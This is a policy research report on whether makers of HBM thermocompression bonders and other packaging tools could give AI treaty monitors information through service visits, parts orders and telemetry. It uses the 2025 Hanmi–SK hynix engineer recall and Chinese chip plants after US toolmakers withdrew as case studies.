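# Packaging toolmakers as a source of information for AI treaty monitors: service, parts, software and home-state law

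## Packaging tools, their makers and what a monitor would ask of them

Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely in one package that they work almost as a single chip. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, need data faster than ordinary memory on a circuit board can deliver. Manufacturers therefore stack memory chips vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and mount several stacks beside the processor in one package. Both jobs need specialised machines, and much of this equipment comes from a few firms in Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, Austria, Singapore and Hong Kong.

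Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling accelerators. Such an agreement needs a monitor, a body that checks whether states comply, and the monitor would want to know where packaging is done and how much. It could ask the states that host the plants. It might also learn from the toolmakers, who install and repair the machines, sell parts for them and write their software, though how much the toolmakers can know depends on what the machines do.

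### How a stack of memory comes together

HBM is made of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Each stack has a base chip with typically eight, twelve or sixteen memory chips above it. Thousands of metal-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, run through the chips and carry signals between layers. According to TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026), HBM relies on these vias, extremely thin chips and finely spaced connections, and packaging is a growing limit on supply.

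Before memory chips are stacked, a grinder thins the silicon wafer to a few tens of micrometres and a dicing tool cuts it into separate chips. Each chip has rows of tiny metal pillars tipped with solder. A thermocompression bonder, or TC bonder, then joins one chip to the next under high temperature and pressure, according to Digital Today.

A chip typically enters the bonder on a sheet of adhesive tape, among hundreds of others from the same wafer. The machine pushes the tape up from beneath, and a pick-up tool with small vacuum holes lifts the chip off. The chip is so thin that it bends easily, and a badly adjusted tool can crack it. The chip then passes to the bond head, the moving part that aligns, heats and presses it. Cameras photograph marks on the chip and on the layer below, and software calculates how far the two are out of line. Motors then shift and turn the chip until its solder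 tips are aligned over their pads to within a micrometre or two.

The head comes down until a sensor registers contact. A heater in the head heats the solder past its melting point, around 220 °C for common tin-silver alloys, while the head controls force and height. Too much pressure squeezes solder sideways into the neighbouring connection, and too little leaves gaps. The head cools while still holding the chip, so the solder hardens before the chip can move. The vacuum releases the chip, the head rises, and the next chip goes on top.

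Memory makers bond their stacks in different ways. Samsung and Micron put an adhesive film between the layers, which has to flow and harden during bonding. SK hynix, the Korean firm that leads in HBM, uses its bonders to fix the chips in place and then melts the solder of the whole stack in an oven. The same number of finished stacks can therefore require different machine hours and cause different wear, which makes it harder to infer output from either.

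Errors also compound as stacks get taller. If 99 of every 100 placements succeed, only about 89 percent of twelve-layer stacks will be free of errors, compared with about 99 percent if 999 of every 1,000 succeed. A slight drift in temperature or alignment is therefore expensive, so plants have a reason to keep the toolmaker's engineers nearby.

The bonder has a second use later, when a packaging plant builds an accelerator by placing the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin slab of silicon with wiring that connects them. The industry calls this 2.5D packaging, and the best-known version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026) describes machines for this step that the Korean toolmaker Hanmi Semiconductor showed in Shanghai in March 2026.

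A rival method, hybrid bonding, joins copper directly to copper without solder, which makes stacks thinner. Some in the industry expected HBM4, the current generation, to require it. Then the standards body JEDEC relaxed the height limit for a stack to 775 micrometres, and Evertiq (2025), citing a Hanmi release, reported that TC bonders could still make HBM4. Monitors would have to update any list of machines to watch as the technology changes, and a relaxed standard can delay that change by a generation.

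For a monitor, the stacking step has an attractive property: it is countable. Let $B$ be the number of bonders at work on HBM, $r$ the chips each places in an hour, $h$ the hours each runs in a year, $s$ the stacks in one accelerator and $n$ the memory chips in one stack. The stacks they make can then supply at most

$$A = \frac{B \cdot r \cdot h}{s \cdot n}$$

accelerators a year. Take ten bonders that each place 400 chips an hour for 6,000 hours, figures chosen only for the arithmetic. They make 24 million placements. An accelerator with eight stacks of twelve chips uses 96, so the ceiling is 250,000 accelerators, and one bonder missing from the books is worth 25,000. Rejected stacks push the true number down, and some HBM goes into other products. Still, the formula separates what a monitor needs to find out. Sales records bear on $B$, and records of use bear on $r$ and $h$.

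### The firms that make the machines

The market for HBM bonders is small, and one company dominates it. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* reports revenue shares for January to September 2025 of 71.2 percent for Hanmi, 13.1 percent for SEMES, and 5.6 percent each for ASMPT and Yamaha Robotics. The figures come from a TechInsights market study that Hanmi itself publicised. Hanmi's revenue from these bonders was $247.7 million, which implies a world market of about $348 million for the nine months. Most AI accelerators depend on these machines, yet the market's small size suggests that keeping a complete register of new sales would be a modest clerical task.

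| Toolmaker | Equipment for stacking or packaging | Home jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Hanmi Semiconductor | TC bonders for HBM and for 2.5D packaging | Korea |
| Hanwha Semitech | TC bonders; hybrid bonders in development | Korea |
| SEMES | TC bonders; hybrid bonders in development | Korea (Samsung subsidiary) |
| Besi | Hybrid bonders and other chip-placing machines | Netherlands |
| EV Group | Wafer bonders, including machines that hold a wafer on a carrier for thinning | Austria |
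| ASMPT | TC bonders and other assembly machines | Singapore and Hong Kong |
| Kulicke & Soffa | TC bonders and wire bonders | United States (incorporation) and Singapore (headquarters) |
| Yamaha Robotics, Toray Engineering, Shibaura Mechatronics | TC bonders and other chip bonders | Japan |
| Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Dicing and grinding machines | Japan |

Hanmi leads the market, but the 2025 shares are a poor guide to which toolmakers supply which plants today. Firms outside the top four, including Hanwha Semitech, together held only 4.5 percent. Hanwha launched its TC bonder only in 2025, according to its profile at the industry association SEMI. *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable* (Fan, 2026) reports that sales of these machines had returned the company to profit by the second quarter of 2026. Hanmi and Hanwha are now fighting over bonder patents in a Seoul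 court (Wang, 2026, *Hanmi, Hanwha clash in court over HBM equipment patents*). During that dispute, SK hynix reportedly ordered HBM4 bonders from ASMPT as well (TrendForce, 2025, *SK hynix Reportedly Places HBM4 TC Bonder Order With ASMPT*). So the leading HBM producer buys from at least three toolmakers in at least two jurisdictions. A monitor with only Hanmi's records would see part of SK hynix's production and might mistake it for the whole.

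TrendForce describes Besi as having a strong foothold in hybrid bonding, with SEMES, Hanwha and LG Electronics developing their own machines.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* that Hanmi is expanding its output and warns that orders could exceed supply from 2027. Chiang (2026) reports in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* that by October 2026 the company was showing five 2.5D packaging systems beside its HBM4 bonder, and that another model, the Wide TC Bonder, was due in 2027.

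A toolmaker can know details of a sale that it doesn't disclose. In September 2026, Hanmi began supplying 2.5D bonders to a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, the first time Korean equipment of this kind had qualified for a Taiwanese foundry's production line (이, 2026, *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보*). Hanmi disclosed neither the buyer nor the size of the contract, and 이's report puts the estimated volume just under the level at which Korean rules require a public filing. Anyone tracking packaging capacity through stock-exchange announcements would have missed the sale.

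### What the treaty drafts ask for

The website If Anyone Builds It, companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence. The notes to the treaty's Article VI, on chip production, propose starting with HBM production, processor chip fabrication and later steps, including packaging, testing and server assembly. They add "key inputs" but do not list bonders. The one example they give is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns and which only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

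The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, has published a closely related version with the articles written out in full. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes advanced-packaging tools in its definition of "AI chip manufacturing equipment". Under its Article VI, a technical body coordinates monitoring of production from the fabrication of HBM and processors through to assembly, and production halts at any facility where tracking is not in place. The article also forbids the sale or transfer of manufacturing equipment unless the technical body authorises and tracks it. Even between member states, such a transfer needs consensus in an executive council, which initially consists of the United States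 and China. Transfers to buyers outside the agreement face a presumption of refusal.

Under these rules, the monitor would learn about every new bonder reported to it, but much less about those already in factories when the agreement began. The provisions do not mention repair visits, software updates or replacement parts. Scher and colleagues leave the methods of production monitoring to an unwritten annex, which could include toolmakers' reports, but the draft does not call for them.

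Scher and colleagues come closest to the idea in an appendix on locating existing chips. They propose gathering past sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They also propose interviewing people who have worked around data centres, including the technicians who install the air conditioning. Field service engineers, who install and repair a toolmaker's machines at the customer's plant, could give similar information about a packaging line, though Scher and colleagues do not make that connection.

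*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the plainest case for tracking equipment. It notes that following specialised equipment and materials could help identify all relevant chip plants, but to save space it refers readers to other work on the supply chain. The study also says that leading chipmakers and their governments will resist inspections that could expose trade secrets, which is one reason a monitor might want sources outside the plant.

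*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an older MIRI report, goes into more detail on the firms. It proposes a registry in which key parts of the supply chain list their production sites, and custody records in which firms document the movement of components. It also proposes that intelligence agencies and an international body track inputs "from raw materials to EUV machines", a step it rates as moderately feasible within one to three years. The registry or the custody records could be interpreted as covering a bonder maker, but the report does not name toolmakers among those who would report. Its proposals cover the movement and location of items, not their later servicing.

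None of these provisions obliges a toolmaker to report on machines it has already sold. A later survey, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), sorts the policies in eight proposals into categories but has no category for reports by toolmakers. Six of the eight proposals include tracking of chip production, three include inspections of chip plants, and two include export controls on plant equipment.

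This may be deliberate. If a monitor follows every processor from fabrication onward, a hidden packaging line has nothing to package. Koopmanschap and Barten think that secret plants cannot make frontier AI chips today, and they expect equipment tracking to be useful mainly later, if smaller and simpler plants become dangerous. MIRI likewise calls the supply chain narrow enough to watch, though it concedes that China has an emerging one. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the tracking works from the first day and that no state has put processors or memory aside beforehand. If either assumption fails, an independent count of bonders would be an easy way to check what states declare. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could count lithography machines to set an upper limit on a plant's possible output,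 and the same reasoning applies to bonders.

### Three kinds of record

A toolmaker learns about its machines after the sale through service visits, parts orders and machine data.

Service visits are the most direct source of information. An engineer who commissions a bonder knows its address, serial number and configuration, and can usually see what stands next to it. A sales record may contain only the buyer's name. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the same limit in records of finished chips, which trace most chips to an owner but not necessarily to a building. Service visits, however, happen only when the customer wants them, so they miss a plant that trains its own technicians, or one that moves a bonder and never calls for help.

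Parts orders continue between visits. Heating and pressing wear out components of the bond head, so a plant that uses its machines heavily should buy replacements more often, though how closely purchases track output depends on how long the parts last. An order also needs a delivery address. If a state has declared ten bonders and its plants order parts for twenty, the monitor has a reason to ask questions. But a customer can stockpile parts, buy copies from another supplier, or have everything sent to a declared plant and then move it elsewhere.

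Machine data, or telemetry, would be the best evidence of quantity. A bonder's controller can log placements, temperatures, forces and faults, and a placement counter gives $r$ and $h$ in the formula directly. But the toolmaker may never receive those logs, because the machine sits on the customer's network and the customer decides what leaves it. Detailed logs also reveal the bonding recipe, the kind of secret that Harack and colleagues expect firms and governments to protect. A bare count of placements would reveal far less.

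Wasil and colleagues separate verification methods that a state can use without the suspected state's permission, such as satellite images and customs data, from those that need access to its territory. All three kinds of toolmaker record fall between these. The home state can collect them from a company on its own soil without asking anyone abroad, but they exist only because a foreign plant let the engineer in or placed the order. Monitoring through these records therefore depends on the suspected state's firms continuing to do business with the toolmaker.

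### Monitoring and denial

Export policy has mostly used this kind of dependence to stop or slow production by withholding tools, parts or service. A monitor would use it to obtain information. Lists of policy options tend to put denial and information-gathering side by side. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), for example, lists restrictions on equipment and materials next to surveillance and inspection of chip plants, as separate entries.

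In practice they interfere with each other, because a toolmaker that leaves a plant can no longer observe it. Its engineers stop visiting, it stops taking parts orders, and it stops receiving any data the machines sent back. The machines may keep running with local technicians and substitute parts, but the supplier then knows only where they used to be. Chinese memory makers were reportedly ordering more TC bonders as they expanded production of HBM2, an older generation, according to TrendForce (2025). Every foreign bonder in those plants is a possible source of information for as long as its maker services it.

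MIRI's draft has this problem. Its presumption of refusal for states outside the agreement cuts off new tools where the monitor has no inspectors. That may well be the right decision, because a bonder delivered to such a state adds capacity for years, and being able to observe its use would do little to offset that. But refusal also leaves the monitor with less information about those states, which the draft does not take into account.

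Denying parts and service cuts off information only gradually, since a refused order still shows that someone wanted the part. The threat of withdrawal can also help monitoring if a supplier makes continued service conditional on the customer's consent to reporting. But the threat loses force once it is carried out, and each time a government forces a withdrawal, other customers have more reason to train their own technicians and find their own parts. A monitor that wants records for decades would therefore prefer suppliers to keep serving their customers, even in places where an export-control office would rather they withdrew.

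### The legal terms

Different kinds of rules let a government make a toolmaker disclose different things. Following a single bonder over its life is enough to show how the rules differ.

When the bonder leaves the factory, the exporter checks the *control list*, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need government permission to go abroad. Entries generally describe equipment by type and technical performance rather than by brand. If the bonder is not on the list, it can usually leave the country with an ordinary customs declaration, unless the buyer or the intended use triggers another restriction.

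If the bonder is on the list, the exporter needs a *licence*, which permits one shipment or a class of shipments. A licence can carry conditions, such as requiring the exporter to name the final user or confirm delivery, and these already provide a way to collect information. Scher and Thiergart imagine member states sharing one set of export controls, which would in effect require a licence from an international authority.

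Two years later the bond head drifts out of alignment and an engineer flies out to fix it. No machine crosses a border, so a rule about goods does not cover the visit. The visit would need permission under a *services control*, which applies to repair, advice and technical help even when nobody exports any goods. Governments have used such controls to deny help, but requiring permits also gives them a list of visits.

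A *reporting duty* requires a firm to tell an authority certain facts, at fixed dates or after a given event, whether or not the firm needed permission for what it did. It could cover a heater too ordinary to be on any control list. This rule is the most useful of them for monitoring, because it provides information without blocking any activity. If the home state passes the reports to a treaty monitor, the result is a supplier declaration.

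Reports can be false, so a state may also want an *inspection power*, the right of its officials to enter premises, read records and examine equipment. That power normally ends at the border. Dutch officials with this power could read service files at Besi's offices in the Netherlands, but they would need the host state's consent to examine a Besi machine in a plant in Asia.

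## Hanmi withdraws its engineers from SK hynix, 2025

In April 2025, Hanmi recalled the service engineers it had stationed at SK hynix's HBM plants and kept them away for about six weeks. The two companies had fallen out over a rival's bonders, and no government had asked Hanmi to withdraw the engineers. The dispute gives some idea of how valuable on-site service is to a plant that makes AI memory, and of what the engineers there can see.

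### From sole supplier to recall

Hanmi had been SK hynix's only supplier of TC bonders since 2017, according to *The TC Bonder Drama* (Wang, 2025), a digest of Korean press reports. The arrangement was lucrative for Hanmi, whose 2024 revenue was a record 558.9 billion won, with an operating margin of 46 percent (DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix-Hanmi alliance fractures as Korean memory giant seeks new suppliers*). In September 2024 Hanmi set up a team of more than 40 people, with 25 vehicles, to serve only SK hynix (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Dedicated A/S Team for SK Hynix*), and it did not charge for maintenance.

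The monopoly ended late that year, when ASMPT also began supplying SK hynix. In December 2024 Hanmi sued a third toolmaker, Hanwha Semitech, for patent infringement. Hanmi alleged that two employees who had worked on its bonder took technology with them to Hanwha, and it reportedly sought 2.5 billion won in damages (The Asia Business Daily, *Hanmi Semiconductor and Hanwha Semitek Legal Battle over 'TC Bonder'*). Hanwha said it had developed its machine through its own research.

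SK hynix bought from Hanwha anyway, signing two contracts in March 2025 worth 21 billion won each, for a total of 12 bonders. HBM orders were surging, HBM4 production was close, and SK hynix wanted more than one supplier. Hanmi's chairman, Kwak Dong-shin, predicted that Hanwha would get only small orders that came to nothing, according to The Asia Business Daily.

Hanmi then raised its prices for SK hynix by 25 to 28 percent, the first increase since supply began in 2017, according to *Hanmi hikes TCB equipment prices by nearly 30% for SK Hynix* (Tsai and Ke). *Hanmi Semiconductor hikes key HBM equipment price, likely impacts SK Hynix* (Chen and Hsiao) dates the rise to 1 April and puts it at 25 percent. Hanmi also started charging for maintenance, which had been free, and withdrew its engineers during April.

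Most observers took the recall as a protest against the Hanwha order. Wang relays a second explanation, that Hanmi wanted its engineers free for Micron, the American memory maker, which had just ordered about 50 bonders. Both could be true. Micron was paying 30 to 40 percent more per machine than SK hynix, according to AI Gossip (2025), an investment-platform account summarising a report by the Korean trade paper The Elec. Customers abroad supplied 90 percent of Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025, up from about 41 percent in 2024 (The Asia Business Daily's *Micron Sweeps Up TC Bonders"... Korean Memory HBM Leadership Under Threat*), so Hanmi could risk annoying SK hynix, its oldest HBM customer.

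SK hynix's purchasing staff went to Hanmi's headquarters to ask it to reconsider. They feared that problems with repairs and maintenance would lower HBM output. TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) reports that SK hynix also began reviewing alternatives to everything it bought from Hanmi, more than ten types of equipment. Industry sources cited there said SK hynix was also preparing for hybrid bonding in stacks of sixteen or more layers, where Hanmi had little production experience, and gave this as a further motive for the review.

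In May SK hynix placed orders with both Korean firms. Hanwha's contract, signed on 16 May, brought its total since March to 80.5 billion won. Hanmi's order was worth 42.8 billion won, about $30.7 million. Tsai and Wang's *Hanmi engineers return to SK Hynix after US$30.7 million TCB order* reported that by 28 May Hanmi had confirmed its engineers were going back.

### How many engineers, and how many bonders

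The first reports said Hanmi had withdrawn dozens of engineers. A week later AI Gossip (2025) relayed a figure of 50 to 60, and in December TrendForce put it at about 60. This is consistent with the team's size the previous autumn, when it numbered more than 40.

It is less clear whether any Hanmi engineers stayed behind. DIGITIMES reports that Hanmi removed all its service engineers from SK hynix's factories, and calls the step unprecedented in the equipment business. Wang mentions only the HBM line in Icheon, south-east of Seoul. SK hynix also has plants further south in Cheongju, where Hanmi had opened an office in April 2024.

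No published account gives the number of bonders these engineers looked after, but order values allow a rough estimate. SK hynix ordered 358.7 billion won of Hanmi's HBM bonders between the second half of 2023 and June 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor, HBM TC Bonder SK Hynix Cumulative Orders 358.7 Billion Won*. Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, cites an estimated price of about 3 billion won a machine for the May 2025 order. At that price, the earlier orders covered about 120 bonders. If the 3 billion won already included the price rise, the older machines cost closer to 2.4 billion won each, and the orders covered about 150.

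Each engineer would then have covered two or three bonders. The estimate leaves out machines from before mid-2023 and any that SK hynix ordered between June 2024 and the recall. It also assumes that Hanmi had delivered everything by April 2025 and that the engineers worked only on bonders, though Hanmi had sold SK hynix plenty of other equipment. Even with one engineer to five machines, Hanmi would have had many people working close to a small number of tools.

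The coverage mentions no lost output or lower yield at SK hynix during the six weeks, only the fear of a loss and then the settlement. There may still have been a loss. A memory maker has little reason to publicise a dip in yield while customers are testing its next product, and outsiders could easily miss the effect of a small dip on a quarter's shipments.

### After the return

Hanmi later returned with more staff, announcing an office in Icheon on 2 June 2025 (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Opens Office in Icheon, Gyeonggi Province*). Three days later it launched Silver Phoenix, a team of more than 50 specialists with 30 vehicles, to maintain and tune the TC Bonder 4, its machine for HBM4 (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Launches 'Silver Phoenix' TC Bonder Team Dedicated to HBM4 Production*). In February 2026 it expanded its Cheongju office (The Asia Business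 Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Opens Cheongju Office*).

Hanwha also assigned bonder developers and service staff to a technology centre that it opened beside SK hynix's Icheon site on 27 May 2025, as the dispute was ending. The practice extends beyond Korea. Hanmi set up a Singapore subsidiary in October 2025 so that its engineers could support Micron from nearby (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Establishes Hanmi Singapore Subsidiary*). Manufacturing Dive reports that Hanmi also plans to open a Californian office by the end of 2026, with engineers who will help in person at new American plants.

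SK hynix spread its purchases among suppliers. By December 2025 it was using about 50 bonders for HBM4, roughly half of them from ASMPT, according to TrendForce. Its orders from Hanmi totalled 55.2 billion won in 2025, compared with 150 billion in a single order in June 2024. The dispute may not explain all of that fall. 권 (2026), in *한미반도체, 442억 SK하이닉스 HBM4 본딩 장비 수주*, gives the 2025 total and also says that SK hynix held back on new equipment generally from the second half of that year, while it was changing over to HBM4.

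Orders picked up in June 2026, when Hanmi told the stock exchange about a contract worth 44.2 billion won. The Korea Times' *SK hynix orders new equipment worth $28.7 mil. for next-gen HBM4* (2026) gives the value as $28.7 million. Hong estimates that the contract covers 14 or 15 machines of an upgraded model for HBM4, and 권 reports that they were bound for Cheongju.

The patent fight has outlasted the service dispute. Hanwha sued Hanmi in turn in 2025, over three patents on flux, the chemical that strips oxide from the chip's surface so that the solder will join. Hanwha holds a patent on inspecting flux with blue light, and it contends that Hanmi's white light infringes because white light contains blue. The court had scheduled a hearing for 3 November 2026, with an hour's technical presentation from each side, but postponed it after both firms agreed to mediation, which Korea's patent tribunal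 had recommended in October (권 (2026), in *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기*). A settlement would bind them as a court settlement does, but agreeing to mediate does not commit either firm to settle, and neither has disclosed terms.

Tsai and Kuo, in *Hanwha Semitech and Hanmi Semiconductor escalate HBM equipment patent dispute*, expect that a ban on making and selling infringing bonders would probably not affect those already delivered. The verdict may therefore have little effect on a count of bonders in use.

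### What the recall bought Hanmi

Hanmi got an order in May but did not regain its monopoly. By then, Hanwha's contracts were worth nearly twice as much as that order. SK hynix was expanding and might have placed the order anyway, so the sequence of recall, order and return suggests but does not show that the recall prompted the order.

The trouble the companies took over on-site service is the better evidence that it has bargaining value. SK hynix sent people to plead for the engineers, and Hanwha put up a building next door to look after its bonders when only some of them had been installed. A government that made continued service conditional on reporting would therefore be using something customers value, at least where they are used to resident engineers.

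The same customers can defend themselves by buying from two or more suppliers, but this takes time to arrange. Hanwha signed its first contract on 14 March 2025 and had some bonders in full operation by 28 May, nearly eleven weeks later. Hanmi's June 2026 contract allowed twelve weeks for delivery. If SK hynix had ordered replacements on the day the engineers left, the engineers would have been back before the machines arrived. A second supplier therefore helps only if its bonders are already installed, and even then its engineers may be unable to repair the first supplier's machines. Using a second supplier can also carry legal risk. Hanwha pledged land and buildings worth about 80.3 billion won to SK hynix as security for its contracts, a step that analysts connected with the patent suit.

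Dual sourcing also divides the information between suppliers. By late 2025 Hanmi had records for perhaps half of SK hynix's HBM4 machines, and ASMPT, which is based outside Korea, had the rest. A state that feared monitoring through its suppliers would have good reason to split its orders across jurisdictions, and could plausibly say it was only managing commercial risk.

The case is weak evidence of how long bonders can run without their maker, because six weeks is short. SK hynix had used Hanmi's bonders for eight years and, by one account, had helped develop them, so its technicians presumably knew them well. It also had ASMPT's machines to fall back on and could expect a settlement. A plant with new bonders and inexperienced staff might have struggled within days, while one that had stocked parts and trained for a cut-off might have carried on much longer. American toolmakers' longer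 absence from Chinese chip plants is a better test.

### What the engineers could have told a monitor

Hanwha says its staff in Icheon install and inspect new bonders, work on how the process runs, respond to problems, and relay the customer's requests to the designers (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*). Hanmi's engineers presumably did much the same, and someone who does that work every day learns a good deal about the production line.

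The number of tools is the easiest thing for the engineers to track. With one engineer for every two or three machines, the team would know each Hanmi bonder by its position on the floor and would soon notice if one disappeared or an unfamiliar one arrived.

Engineers on site would also know which machines were in use, and sales records can be badly misleading about that. At the March 2025 price, Hanwha's 80.5 billion won of contracts comes to about 23 bonders. Yet TrendForce reported in December that SK hynix was using none of Hanwha's machines for HBM4. A monitor working from invoices might have added all 23 to SK hynix's HBM4 capacity, a mistake that an engineer on site could have corrected.

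Exact running hours are harder for engineers to report. A resident engineer knows whether a bonder ran all week or stood idle for a day with a fault, but a yearly total needs the machine's own log. Engineers could estimate utilisation well enough for a monitor to tell a busy line from a mothballed one, but they could not give the number of placements to within ten percent.

A bonder's model often indicates which product it is used to make. Hanmi, for example, sells the TC Bonder 4 for HBM4 and built a service team around it. The model may not identify the bonding process, since Hanmi's bonders can handle both the film process that Samsung and Micron use and SK hynix's method, according to a report cited by Wang. The engineers who set up the machine know which process it is running and probably how many layers are in the stack, but they are unlikely to know how many finished stacks pass their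 final tests or whose accelerators the memory goes into.

Hanmi lost this day-to-day view during the recall. At the illustrative rates used earlier for the bonder formula, 120 machines could stack enough memory in six weeks for nearly 350,000 accelerators. Returning engineers can count the machines again and, if the customer allows it, read the counters, but they cannot determine what the plant made in the meantime or whether a bonder left and came back. An argument over prices and a rival's order was enough to cause this gap, so if service visits stopped suddenly at another plant, a monitor would have reason to ask the toolmaker why, but not yet to accuse the state.

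## Chinese chip plants after American toolmakers left

Some Chinese chip plants have worked without their American toolmakers for four years, much longer than the six weeks Hanmi's engineers stayed away from SK hynix. These plants make chips rather than package them, and the machines that lost support mostly deposit thin films on wafers, etch patterns into them or inspect them, so they are only loosely comparable to bonders. They are still the best available evidence of how long chip equipment runs after its maker leaves. If a plant can run for years without its toolmakers, a monitor cannot take an end to service calls as proof that production has stopped.

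### Fujian Jinhua, 2018

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company with a new $6 billion DRAM plant in Jinjiang, on China's south-east coast. In late October 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American exports to it. The Justice Department also charged it with conspiring to steal Micron's trade secrets, but a US judge acquitted it in 2024.

Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) describes the toolmakers' departures from Jinhua. Staff from Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, left on the day Washington announced the ban. KLA-Tencor and Lam Research, also American, recalled their engineers, and the Dutch firm ASML pulled out within days, abandoning its work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees found out only after the engineers had gone.

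At the time of the ban, Jinhua had a pilot line that produced about 5,000 usable wafers a month. Its deadline for starting full-scale production, of about 60,000 a month, was only months away. In November the site for its second factory was still an empty field.

Accounts differ on how long the pilot line kept running. Bloomberg's sources said that Jinhua meant to keep producing, trucks were still delivering chemicals, and the Beijing toolmaker Naura was still shipping equipment. A day later, SemiMedia's *The US ban has caused JHICC operations to stagnate?* (2018) cited media reports of a complete shutdown. Early in 2019 the Financial Times reported that production would halt by March, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. If that forecast was right and the line had not already stopped, it ran for four or five months after the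 suppliers left.

Even so, those months do not measure how long a machine lasts without its maker, because the plant may have run out of materials and teachers while its machines still worked. The Financial Times blamed a shortage of imported materials, not broken tools. Jinhua was also losing the people teaching it to make DRAM. Its technology partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, suspended their joint research on 31 October, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent went home. One person involved in setting up the partnership said Jinhua had made more progress on yield, the share of chips that work, than outsiders realised, according to the Financial Times text carried by BusinessDay.

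The effect on expansion is much clearer. ASML's engineers were setting up a line, and the work stopped when they left. A new plant depends most on its toolmakers while they are installing the machines.

### YMTC after October 2022

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, is China's leading maker of NAND flash, the memory that keeps data when the power is off. Its lines were already in production when new American export rules took effect in October 2022. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam began withdrawing staff within days, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff and paused upgrades to installed machines.

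KLA's lawyers emailed staff in China telling them to end sales and service to "advanced fabs" (chip plants) at 11:59 p.m. on 11 October, according to *KLA to stop chip tool supply to customers in China* (Roh and Bae, 2022). The notice covered plants making NAND with 128 or more layers, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and advanced logic chips. Reuters (2022) also listed the DRAM maker CXMT and the contract chipmaker SMIC among the affected customers.

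In the short time before the rules took effect, YMTC tried to buy all the machines and spare parts it could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. One person told Bloomberg that stockpiled components would probably keep some of its lines running.

Forecasters expected the stockpile to help for only a limited time. In December 2022 the US put YMTC on its Entity List, which names firms that American suppliers need a licence to serve. TrendForce's *YMTC Could Abandon Market for 3D NAND Flash by 2024* (2022) cited the difficulty of getting parts and technical support, and predicted that YMTC's output, measured in bits, would shrink by 7 percent in 2023 instead of growing by 60 percent, as originally forecast.

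YMTC is still in the market. It used 98.02 percent of its NAND capacity in the first quarter of 2026, nearly three and a half years after the engineers left, according to its parent company's prospectus, quoted in *长存控股闯关IPO* (周, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that YMTC's first two production phases can process about 160,000 wafers a month and are running at full capacity. It also cites a Counterpoint Research estimate that YMTC shipped 14 percent of the world's NAND in the second quarter, behind only Samsung and SK hynix.

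CXMT also kept operating. It forecast revenue of 110 to 120 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, more than seven times the figure for a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026). But revenue is a poor guide to physical output in a boom, because prices rise. YMTC's average selling price in the first quarter was 173 percent above its 2025 average, Baptista reported for Reuters in August 2026.

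These figures describe whole plants, so they don't show how long a machine lasts without support. A plant that scraps a broken American etcher and installs a Chinese one can still report 98 percent utilisation. YMTC also kept some foreign help, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could continue servicing their machines in China. In October 2022, ASML told its American employees to stop supporting Chinese customers, but that order did not cover its other staff.

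Lam's machines are a better test. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that Lam suspended equipment and services to Chinese customers after the October 2022 rules. TechNode (2024), citing Bloomberg and TechInsights, reported in September that YMTC was giving more of its production steps to Chinese tools but still relied on key machines from Lam and ASML. So at least some of Lam's machines apparently stayed useful for almost two years without normal support from Lam. It is unknown how many had failed by then or how well the rest were running.

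### What the withdrawal cost YMTC

YMTC did badly in 2023, but how much the toolmakers' departure contributed is unknown. The parent company lost 19.2 billion yuan that year and wrote down its unsold chips by 11.35 billion yuan (张, *长江存储科创板IPO已受理*). Low prices were hurting memory makers everywhere. *Tech war* (Pan) reports that YMTC cut up to 70 percent of its orders from Naura, and attributes the cuts to both the sanctions and the market. Fortune (2023) cites reports that YMTC was delaying a new plant and laying off a tenth of its staff.

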